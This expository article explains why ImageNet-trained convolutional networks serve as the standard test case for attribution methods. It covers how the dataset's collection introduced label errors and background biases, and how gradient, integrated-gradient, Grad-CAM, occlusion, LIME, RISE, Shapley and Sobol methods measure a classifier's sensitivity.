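# ImageNet as a test case for sensitivity analysis of convolutional classifiers, and its hidden biases

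## Why are networks trained on ImageNet the usual test case?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs presented in 2009. Computer vision researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. By November 2024, other publications had cited the original ImageNet paper more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

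Researchers who develop methods for explaining a classifier's decisions mostly test those methods on networks trained on ImageNet. The photographs contain regularities that predict the label without being the object, such as typical backgrounds, surface textures, accompanying objects and watermarks. A network can learn to use these regularities, which then affect conclusions about what the network has learned and which explanation method works.

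### The photographs and the network

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. They ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories and kept the list of categories fixed from 2012. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "a model trained on ImageNet" typically means a classifier trained on this 2012 subset, and "ImageNet" alone means the same subset.

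ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Most explanation studies run their tests on the validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 per class. The organisers withhold the labels of a further 100,000 test images. The classes include animals, tools, foods and a few kinds of scene, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Each image has exactly one label, even when it shows several things. A photograph of a dog with a ball is labelled as either a dog or a ball, and a classifier that predicts that label is scored as correct, whatever in the photograph led to the prediction.

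A convolutional network is a classifier that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes one trained on ImageNet. The network's first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. The network sets negative values to zero, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes the resulting smaller grids to the next layer, which applies its own filters. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

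The last layers combine these grids into one number per class, the class score or logit. A step called softmax then turns the thousand scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. The probability of one class can therefore rise because another class's score fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the class score instead. Training adjusts the filters until the correct labels receive high probabilities, without using any information about where the object is in the photograph.

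### A regularity, a reliance and a map

Sensitivity analysis measures how a classifier's output changes when a part or a property of its input changes. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) tested how three ImageNet networks respond to changes in whole-image properties. One of them, ResNet18, classified 69.7% of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% when they shifted the hues, to 55.9% in greyscale and to 57.1% when they erased a rectangle, while mirroring the image made almost no difference (69.6%). Colour evidently affects this network's accuracy, though the size of each drop also depends on how strongly the experimenters altered the images.

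Averages of this kind don't show which part of a particular photograph mattered. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a picture meant to show this. It gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to one prediction.

Suppose that most of the goldfinches in a training set sit at a garden feeder, and that a network correctly labels a new photograph of a goldfinch at a feeder. The feeder is a possible cue, a property of the image that a classifier could use to predict the label. Counting photographs is enough to establish that goldfinches and feeders occur together in the data, but only an experiment on the network can show whether it relies on the feeder, that is, whether its goldfinch score drops when the feeder is removed and the bird stays. An attribution map with high values on the feeder is the output of a separate procedure and may or may not reflect this reliance.

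Each of these can occur without the others. The network may ignore the feeder because the bird's plumage is enough to classify the image. It may depend heavily on the feeder while the map marks only the bird, or the map may mark the feeder only because it has sharp edges. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows what the network used, whether or not a person finds the result sensible.

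*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a map that is faithful but does not look sensible. If every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn the cross. A map that marks the cross is then correct, but a doctor looking for the tumour will call it bad.

### How ImageNet networks became the standard

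Both of the early techniques that later work built on were introduced using networks trained on ImageNet. Simonyan and colleagues computed how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the class score, which takes a single backward pass through the network and no annotation beyond the image labels. They expected the most influential pixels to "correspond to the object location", and tested this by turning their maps into boxes and entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, a respectable result for a by-product of a classifier, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on object locations. The test also set a precedent by treating overlap with the object as the sign of a good map. Overlap shows that pixels on the object influence the score, but it doesn't rule out influence from the background.

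Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context, so they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. They called this a sensitivity analysis. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the network does localise objects. The printed evidence for this was three photographs. In the same paper, one filter in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects in photographs that otherwise had little in common, which suggests that the network also uses context.

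Later researchers kept using ImageNet networks for several practical reasons, one of which is that the trained networks are free. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days on one graphics card to train theirs. Today a researcher can download the finished weights, the learned numbers that make up a network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) took twelve networks from two public code libraries, PyTorch and timm, and ran its tests on all 50,000 validation images. The popular method Grad-CAM took 30 minutes to process the set with one of those networks, ResNet-50. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists the exact weight files it used, so that anyone can explain the identical network.

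Researchers also use ImageNet because its photographs are realistic. Handwritten digits and the 32-pixel images of CIFAR, another common test set, are easy to work with but look much less like ordinary photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which tested whether explanations help people understand a classifier's failures, chose ImageNet to represent real situations in which it is hard to tell what the model relies on. ImageNet's thousand classes also include pairs that look alike, and that study used the kit fox and the red fox, which its network often confused.

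ImageNet also has annotations showing where the labelled object is in many of its images. Russakovsky and colleagues had workers draw a box around every instance of the object in all the validation images and in 523,966 training images. They had added the localisation task in 2011 to test whether algorithms learn the object "rather than its image context", so the worry about context predates these networks. Other groups later added masks, which mark the object pixel by pixel. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), for example, reports what fraction of a map's positive values falls inside the mask.

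Some studies use only part of ImageNet because they need masks. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) used a 50-class subset that has masks instead of the full set, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) did the same for its localisation scores. The subset leaves out classes that nobody can outline, such as "bookshop". *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) started from 12,419 masks and discarded those that covered more than half the image, which left 7,769. These selections favour objects with a clear outline and plenty of background around them.

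Finally, using ImageNet lets researchers compare a new method with published results. In *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (2025), Hasić drew 10,000 ImageNet images with the same random seed as an earlier paper, which let him compare his numbers with that paper's. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) used ResNet-50 as its reference network because so many earlier papers had used it. Each such choice gives later papers more reason to make the same one, but the results are less comparable than one might hope. Hasić and Krivić (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification*, surveyed 130 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that two-thirds of the accompanying codebases were inconsistent with the publications, so two teams can use the same dataset and network and still run different tests.

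### Current practice

Nobody seems to have counted what share of explanation research uses ImageNet. The closest count comes from a neighbouring field, visual tools for machine learning. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) found that ImageNet was the most common benchmark it lists, but appeared in only 9 papers (17%). Of the systems it reviewed, 38.5% were for convolutional networks.

Recent papers on explanation methods treat ImageNet as a standard test case. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), places it among the most widely used datasets for testing explanations built on concepts. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), call ImageNet the "primary natural imaging benchmark" and ResNet-50 a "canonical convolutional backbone". *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*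 (2026) started with ImageNet, then repeated its tests on pictures of pets and of artificial birds to check that its conclusions were not specific to ImageNet.

The choice of networks is just as stable. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller et al., 2026) and *CASE* (2025) are typical in using both an old design and a newer one.

| Study | Networks | ImageNet material |
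|---|---|---|
| Göller and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet50, ConvNeXt | ten subsets of 80 classes |
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT-Base, CLIP | 5,000 validation images |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 images |
| *CASE* | ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-Large | 1,000 sampled validation images, less those misclassified |
| Hasić | ResNet-50, ResNet-18, MobileNet-v2, ViT | 10,000 images |

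VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers. ResNets add shortcuts that carry earlier results past some layers, and the number in the name gives the depth. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional design that borrows from transformers such as ViT and Swin. CLIP learns from images paired with text. Transformers now appear in most such comparisons, but convolutional networks are still used partly because the analysis tools suit them. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), most attribution methods are tailored to convolutional networks and do not apply directly to vision transformers.

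### The missing answer key

Networks trained on ImageNet are convenient to test, but a researcher can't mark an explanation right or wrong without knowing which cues the network used, and nobody knows that in advance for a network trained on natural photographs. Training selected the cues from whatever predicted the labels, and the selection may differ from one network to the next. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore hold that a correct explanation for real photographs is "fundamentally ill-defined" until someone knows the logic of the particular model.

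The object mask usually stands in for the ground truth, and *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* calls it a proxy. Domeniconi and colleagues explain that it can only be a proxy because some bird species in ImageNet may appear only against particular backgrounds, such as trees, so a network may classify partly by the trees. A map that showed this faithfully would extend beyond the mask and score worse, while a method that outlined the most prominent object, regardless of the network, would score well.

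Human judges do not solve the problem either, since they have their own expectations about what ought to matter. *Sparks of Explainability* treats people's prior knowledge as a major confounding factor on ImageNet, meaning that it varies together with what is being tested and its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the explanation. Someone who can already recognize a fox may predict the network's answer without learning anything from the explanation.

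One option is to build images for which we know what a network must use to classify them. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background gave no information about the class, and networks that reached about 99% accuracy must have used the shapes. This doesn't establish exactly which pixels they used, because a network could tell a filled circle from an empty one without using every pixel of it. The approach also depends on removing the link between class and background, which is still present in ImageNet.

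## How did misleading regularities get into ImageNet?

ImageNet's makers unintentionally linked class to background through the way they collected pictures. They searched the web for class names, then paid people to remove pictures that did not show the right object. Each step favoured some kinds of picture over others, and the people checking looked only for the object.

### Names, searches and votes

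ImageNet's makers took their class names from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". Russakovsky and colleagues chose 1,000 groups as classes so that none was an ancestor of another. That rule excludes pairs such as "dog" and "whippet", but it allows two classes that look alike or usually appear in the same picture. "Desk", "monitor" and "computer keyboard" are separate classes, and most offices contain all three. The class list alone can therefore make accompanying objects predictive of a label.

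For each class, the makers queried several image search engines with its synonyms, longer phrases such as "whippet dog", and translations into languages including Chinese and Spanish. The query also determined the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that a photograph found by searching for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet. Typical backgrounds and viewpoints probably come from this search step. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros distinguished selection bias, where a keyword search favours certain kinds of image, from capture bias, where photographers take pictures of an object in similar ways. When they compared cars from five datasets, the most distinctive ones from ImageNet were racing cars.

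Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a definition of the class and a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained the object. They were told to ignore clutter. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each class, and those votes determined how much agreement the remaining images needed. This voting removes photographs without a goldfinch, but it would keep all of a hundred photographs of goldfinches at feeders. The workers also never saw the other 999 class names, so they couldn't say that another fitted better.

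Tsipras and colleagues tested this filter on 10,000 validation images by asking workers the same question about other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose. So for classes that look alike, the search engine may have influenced the label more than the workers did.

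### Several objects, one label

Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to name every object in those 10,000 images and to say which was the main one. They found 2,156 images with objects from more than one ImageNet class. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the label. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, which has its own ImageNet class.

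Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set. They kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it, and had five people judge the candidate labels for each of the other 24,889 images. About 29% of these images either showed several objects or had two synonymous class names. The share is lower for the whole validation set, which includes the easy images on which the models agreed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, put the whole-set share at 15% to 21%.

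To see what networks do with photographs that show several objects, Beyer and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary classifier that recognises everything in the picture and names one of the objects at random. If an image has *k* correct labels, this classifier matches ImageNet's label with probability 1/*k*, and its expected accuracy on a class is the average of these probabilities. For "desktop computer" that is 29.9%, since 87% of the images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. The older network VGG16 reached 60.0% on this class, and two stronger networks reached 71.1%.

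Recognising the objects isn't enough to score that well, so the networks must also have learned some cue to which object the original search was for. For the helmets, Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the cue might be the presence of both objects. Uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" images, but spiked helmets are rare in "military uniform" images, so a picture with both is probably a "pickelhaube". For the computers, the cue might be the framing of the shot, though neither team isolated it.

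### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, so 99.7% of those labels were correct. Kisel and colleagues compared several later re-examinations of the validation set and found that they agreed on only 33% of the images. On those images, nearly 94% of the original labels were right. In a 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five workers judge each one. Kisel and colleagues report that this study found about 20% errors, but the figure usually quoted from it is "at least 6%", so the 20% should be treated with caution. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an error, because a label can be true of something in the picture without being the best of the thousand.

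Labelling errors cluster in certain classes. An expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues and judged 68% of the "mink" labels correct, 44% for "weasel", 32% for "polecat" and 2% (one image out of 50) for "black-footed ferret". Most of the other 49 "black-footed ferret" images show domestic ferrets, which people keep at home. If a network's "black-footed ferret" score responds to a sofa or a human hand, wrong labels may be the reason.

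Other classes overlap by definition. Kisel and colleagues list 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are special cases of another class (a bathtub is also a tub) or parts of it (a space bar is part of a keyboard). "Laptop" and "notebook" are near-synonyms, while "microphone" and "stage" are distinct things that mostly appear together. In WordNet, "sunglass" means a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which already have a class. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, correctly labelled 73.5% of validation images in the problematic classes and 86.6% in the rest.

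### When a label problem looks like context reliance

Suppose a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a monitor, and the network predicts "monitor". The network has correctly recognised an object in the photograph, but the prediction counts as an error under the ImageNet label. An attribution map for the prediction will probably highlight the monitor, which lies outside the annotated object because ImageNet's boxes cover only the labelled class. The network therefore appears to have relied on the desk's surroundings instead of the desk.

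Images with several objects are common enough in ImageNet to affect overall accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that every network they tested lost more than 10% in accuracy on these images. When they counted the label of any object in the image as correct, the gap almost disappeared.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by covering the monitor and checking more than one class score. The "monitor" score should fall if the network recognises monitors, and the *probability* of "desk" may even rise as it does. If the "desk" class score itself falls, and the filler used to cover the monitor didn't cause the drop, the network is using the monitor as evidence for a desk. The monitor is then a spurious feature, a cue the classifier uses because it often accompanies a class, even though it isn't part of that class. The labels may have encouraged this, because training on photographs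 of desks with monitors, all labelled "desk", rewards a network for connecting the two. "Car wheel" is also a separate ImageNet class, but a wheel is part of a car, so a "sports car" score that depends on the wheel doesn't indicate context reliance.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) similarly sorts networks' mistakes, with separate categories for overlapping classes, images with several valid labels, and spurious correlations. Without the first two categories, a count of mistakes would overstate how often networks go wrong because of context.

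### Objects in the centre of the frame

People tend to centre the object they are photographing. In ImageNet the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark. Standard preprocessing shrinks the image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224-by-224 square, so it relies on the object being near the centre.

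Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested how much position matters. They resized each image to 36 different scales and cropped it around nine points in a three-by-three grid. After dropping the scales and positions that added nothing, they counted an image as solved at a point if any of the remaining crops there produced the right label. The centre did best in every dataset, but for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the worst position trailed it by only about one to five percentage points. The gap was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks find hard, and 23 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and places.

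The test shows that networks can often classify ImageNet photographs from off-centre crops, but the small gap doesn't mean that the objects are spread evenly over the frame. When the image is small, a crop around a corner point still includes most or all of it, and one success among many attempts is enough. Networks can therefore pass the test on large, easily recognised objects with crops from almost any position, even if the objects are all in the middle. How well an explanation method would score by always marking the centre is a separate problem for comparing methods, which this test doesn't measure.

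### Telling one dataset from another

Researchers can detect that a dataset has peculiarities without knowing what they are. In a game they called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier should have done little better than chance. It did much better, even when they cropped the images to show only cars.

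Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a modern convolutional network and a million training images from each dataset. They used large web collections such as YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (images from a general web crawl). For ImageNet, they used the full collection, not the 1,000-class subset.

| Test | Datasets | Chance | Accuracy |
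|---|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros, whole images | twelve, including ImageNet | 8% | 39% |
| Torralba and Efros, cropped cars | five, including ImageNet | 20% | 61% |
| Liu and He | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 33% | 84.7% |
| Liu and He | YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 33% | 92.7% |
| Liu and He | six, including ImageNet | 17% | 69.2% |

Twenty machine-learning researchers who played the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. To check that the network wasn't just memorising, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, and accuracy on new images fell to chance. Blurring the images or adding noise reduced accuracy only modestly, which they took as a sign that the network used more than technical traces such as those left by file compression.

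That last step now looks doubtful. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the web collections differ in the original size of their images, and that shrinking all the images to one size leaves traces of the original size. When they gave 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square (a size typical of DataComp), to networks trained on the game, one network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. They then used a network trained without labels to group the real images by content, and the groups matched the three datasets with only 47% accuracy.

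The 47% may understate how much the content differs, because grouping follows whatever varies most among the pictures and can miss a smaller difference. A simple classifier that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on the same features reached 67%, though it may also have used some of the size traces. They did not test ImageNet, so nobody knows how much of the 92.7% comes from image size.

The game is also limited as a way to study an ImageNet classifier, because a cue can predict the label only if it differs *between* classes. A signature that all ImageNet photographs share shows that the dataset is a particular sample of the world, but it can't help a network tell a goldfinch from a robin.

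### Classifying from blank background

Lior Shamir and colleagues developed a test for class-specific traces in image backgrounds. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from a seemingly empty part of each image's background and train a network on the patches alone. If the network classifies them better than chance, the background contains information about the class. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, report an accuracy of 87.8% on the face collection Yale Faces B, where chance is 3.6%, and 30.8% on the endoscopy images of KVASIR, where chance is 12.5%. Presumably the lighting or camera differed slightly between classes.

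Most of the datasets in these tests come from controlled settings: faces, medical scans, and the household objects on a turntable in COIL-20 and COIL-100. Erukude and colleagues report results only for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and not for the full 1,000 classes. Accuracy on Imagenette was about 17% with the patches, compared with 59% with whole images and 10% by chance.

Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because the corner of a web photograph is seldom blank and may show visible context such as grass, water or sky. Erukude and colleagues tried to separate context from hidden traces with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine components and records their positions. With the transform, accuracy on the patches rose from 27.8% to 31.4% for COIL-20 but fell from 17% to about 13% for Imagenette. They conclude that the transform strengthens traces of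 the imaging process and weakens visible context. If so, Imagenette's background signal is mostly ordinary scenery, which is plausible for pictures from many different cameras, though a change of four points is weak evidence.

### Why the validation set does not reveal the problem

Researchers normally detect overfitting by testing a network on images outside its training set. This works poorly for regularities in ImageNet, because Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the training, validation and test images with the same search strategy, then split them at random. If most goldfinches in the training set appear with feeders, most in the validation set probably will too. A network that relies on the feeder will classify those images correctly, so ignoring the feeder would not improve its accuracy on them.

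The training and validation sets don't match perfectly, since the makers collected the later images up to three years after the training images. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network could score 68% on that class by recognising that building or the view around it.

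Testing a classifier on images from another source can reveal misleading regularities that testing on the validation set misses. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on ImageNet and measured its average precision, a score that rewards ranking images with cars above those without. It scored 57.4% on ImageNet's own test images and 34.4% on average across five other datasets. For people, the score rose from 20.7% to 33.9%, mainly because two of the other datasets were very easy. Changing the dataset alters backgrounds, viewpoints, image quality and difficulty all at once, so a drop in the score isn't enough to identify the regularity behind it. Identifying it requires changing one property of the image and keeping the others fixed.

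## How is a classifier's sensitivity to an image measured?

When researchers change part of a photograph, the effect on the class score depends on how large the change is and what else is visible. Different methods can therefore give different numbers for the same network and photograph.

In an invented example, a photograph of a goldfinch at a feeder is divided into two regions, the bird and the background, which includes the feeder. The network's goldfinch score is 10 for the whole photograph, 8 when only the bird is visible, 5 when only the background is visible, and 1 when a plain filler hides both. These four scores allow more than one reasonable measure of how much the background matters.

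### The gradient of a class score

The smallest possible change is the infinitesimal one behind the maps of Simonyan and colleagues. If *f*(*x*) is the class score for image *x*, the gradient at pixel *i* is

∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. To make a map, a program runs the network forward on the photograph, selects one class score, and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. It then drops the signs and combines the three colour channels into one number per pixel. This took 0.031 seconds per map on ResNet50 when Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, timed several methods.

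A gradient describes only images that are almost identical to the original. Suppose someone gradually fades the background of the goldfinch photograph to plain grey and leaves the bird alone. The score might stay at 10 until the background is half faded, then fall steadily to 8. The slope at the original photograph is zero, so the gradient map leaves the background blank, even though removing the background lowers the score by two points. Because of this effect, called saturation, a low gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores a cue. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen explain in *SAM* (2020) that the gradient comes close to zero wherever the network's output is flat around a pixel's current value, and may then misrepresent the pixel's importance.

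Gradient maps of ordinary ImageNet networks also look like noise to a human eye, and two common variants try to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

(1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + noise)

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. The resulting map usually looks cleaner than the gradient alone, partly because the photograph itself is visible in it. Bansal and colleagues describe the input image as a smoothing filter that does not depend on the model.

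### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by following the whole path from a blank image to the photograph. The user chooses a baseline image *b*, often black, and the attribution of pixel *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*t*

In practice, a program blends the baseline and the photograph in a series of steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline. Fel and colleagues used 80 steps, so one map required about 80 gradient computations. The attributions of all the pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline.

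In the fading example, the baseline is the photograph with the grey background. The score doesn't change over the half of the path nearest the original, and it has a slope of 4 over the other half. The average slope is 2, so integrated gradients gives the background the full two points that the plain gradient missed.

A drawback of integrated gradients is that the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline has *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ = 0 and receives zero, however the network uses it, so with a black baseline the black wing feathers of a goldfinch cannot appear in the map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compared twelve baselines for a variant of the method, including plain colours, random noise, a blurred copy and shuffled pixels. The plain colours stayed within 8.4% of one another on two measures of overlap with the object. The effects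 of the other baselines varied between networks, which makes it hard to recommend one for general use.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces a stack of small grids, and each grid *A*ᵏ shows where one learned feature is present. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over all *Z* cells of a grid, which gives the grid a weight:

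*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*f* / ∂*A*ᵏ(cell)

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ)

Grad-CAM gives a grid a positive weight if a stronger response in that grid would raise the class score. Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. It was the fastest method that Fel and colleagues timed, at 0.015 seconds.

For a standard 224-pixel image, the last grids of ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A map this coarse can't separate a small bird from the perch under it. Each cell also depends on an area of the photograph much larger than its own square, so a high value on the bird may partly reflect the bird's surroundings.

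Whether saturation affects Grad-CAM depends on the network. In a ResNet, only an average and a weighted sum lie between the last grids and the class score, so the gradient there is the same however strong the response is. VGG networks have more nonlinear layers after the last grids, so Grad-CAM's weights can mislead in the same way as pixel gradients.

### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. It is the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus. For each position *i* of the square, the attribution is the drop in score:

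*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with square *i* hidden)

The method needs only the network's output, so it also works on a model that a company offers online without revealing its weights. The network must run once for each position of the square. A 20-pixel square that moves in steps of 20 pixels has 121 positions on a 224-pixel image, while a 29-pixel square that moves in steps of 3 pixels has 4,356.

In the goldfinch photograph, hiding the bird lowers the score from 10 to 5, and hiding the background lowers it from 10 to 8. If the network does not react to the filler itself, these drops of 5 and 2 come from the loss of each region. They add up to 7, but hiding both regions lowers the score by 9. The two regions provide some of the same evidence, so when only one is hidden, the other partly offsets the loss.

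Hiding one part of an image at a time can completely miss duplicated cues, which is a serious gap for someone looking for spurious features. If a network recognises a class from either the object or a watermark, and each is enough for the full score, then hiding only one of them changes nothing and the map is blank. Fel and colleagues give the milder case of a face, where covering an eye or the mouth may hardly matter but covering both may matter a lot.

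### Hiding many regions at once

Several methods hide random sets of regions to get around this problem. One is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It makes hundreds of copies with random superpixels greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and looks for a simple sum that predicts the results. If *z*ₖ is 1 when superpixel *k* is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the numbers *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that minimise

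Σ weight × [*f*(copy) − (*a*₀ + Σₖ *a*ₖ*z*ₖ)]²

over all the copies. Copies that resemble the original get more weight, and *a*ₖ becomes the attribution of superpixel *k*.

If all four versions of the goldfinch photograph have equal weight, the best-fitting sum is 1.5 points, plus 6 if the bird is visible, plus 3 if the background is visible. This sum is off by half a point for every version, because no simple sum can represent the overlap between the regions. As the weight of the version with everything hidden decreases, the fitted values of 6 and 3 move towards the drops of 5 and 2.

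RISE gives each pixel the average score the classifier assigns to randomly masked copies of the image in which that pixel is visible. Mapping one image with the recommended 8,000 copies took 13.2 seconds on ResNet50.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. For images, the participants are regions and the proceeds are the class score. The calculation starts with every region hidden, then reveals the regions one by one in random order and records how much the score rises each time. A region's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over all possible orders.

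The bird and the background in the goldfinch photograph can be added to the blank in either order. If the bird comes first, it adds 7 points to the score (from 1 to 8) and the background then adds 2. If the background comes first, it adds 4 (from 1 to 5) and the bird then adds 5. Each part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 6 for the bird and 3 for the background. These values add up to 9, the difference between the photograph's score and the blank's.

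In general, let *v*(*S*) be the class score when only the regions in set *S* are visible. With *n* regions, the Shapley value of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of regions in it. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* appear before *i*.

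*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) lists four properties that make this formula attractive, and no other formula has all four. The values add up to the total difference in score. Two regions that always contribute equally receive the same value. A region that never changes the score receives zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each region's Shapley value is the sum of its values in those two models.

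Zhou and colleagues also argue that the formula suits single pixels badly. A convolutional filter responds to a whole neighbourhood, so removing one pixel may change nothing as long as its neighbours remain, and every pixel in an important group then gets a value near zero. This argument holds only in a weaker form. The credit for one object may be spread so thinly over thousands of pixels that it is lost in noise, but some pixels must change the score in some combinations, or adding all of them one by one would not change it either. Zhou and colleagues propose the Owen value instead, which first divides the score among groups of pixels and then divides each group's share among its members.

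The number of combinations of regions doubles with every added region, so an 8-by-8 grid has 2⁶⁴, more than 10¹⁹. *Verified SHAP* (2026) reports calculating exact Shapley values for such a grid in 34 seconds, but the network was trained on handwritten digits and its output was constant across many combinations. Exact calculation is also possible when there are few regions. *ShapleyOG* (2026) tested a new estimation method on ResNet18 with photographs cut into 14 superpixels, which allow only 16,384 combinations.

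Otherwise, researchers sample random orders. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, used 100 orders of 64 patches, which gave 6,400 recorded changes in score per photograph. More detailed estimates take far more computation. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) estimated a table that also captures how regions work together, using EfficientNet-B0 and a reduced-size ImageNet photograph of a brown bear. It used 50,000 samples, and each thousand took about an hour.

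### Sobol indices

Sobol indices come from engineering and physics, where analysts use them to find which uncertain input causes most of the variation in a model's output. Fel and colleagues applied them to image regions. They hid regions at random, measured how much the class score varied, and split that variance among the regions and their interactions.

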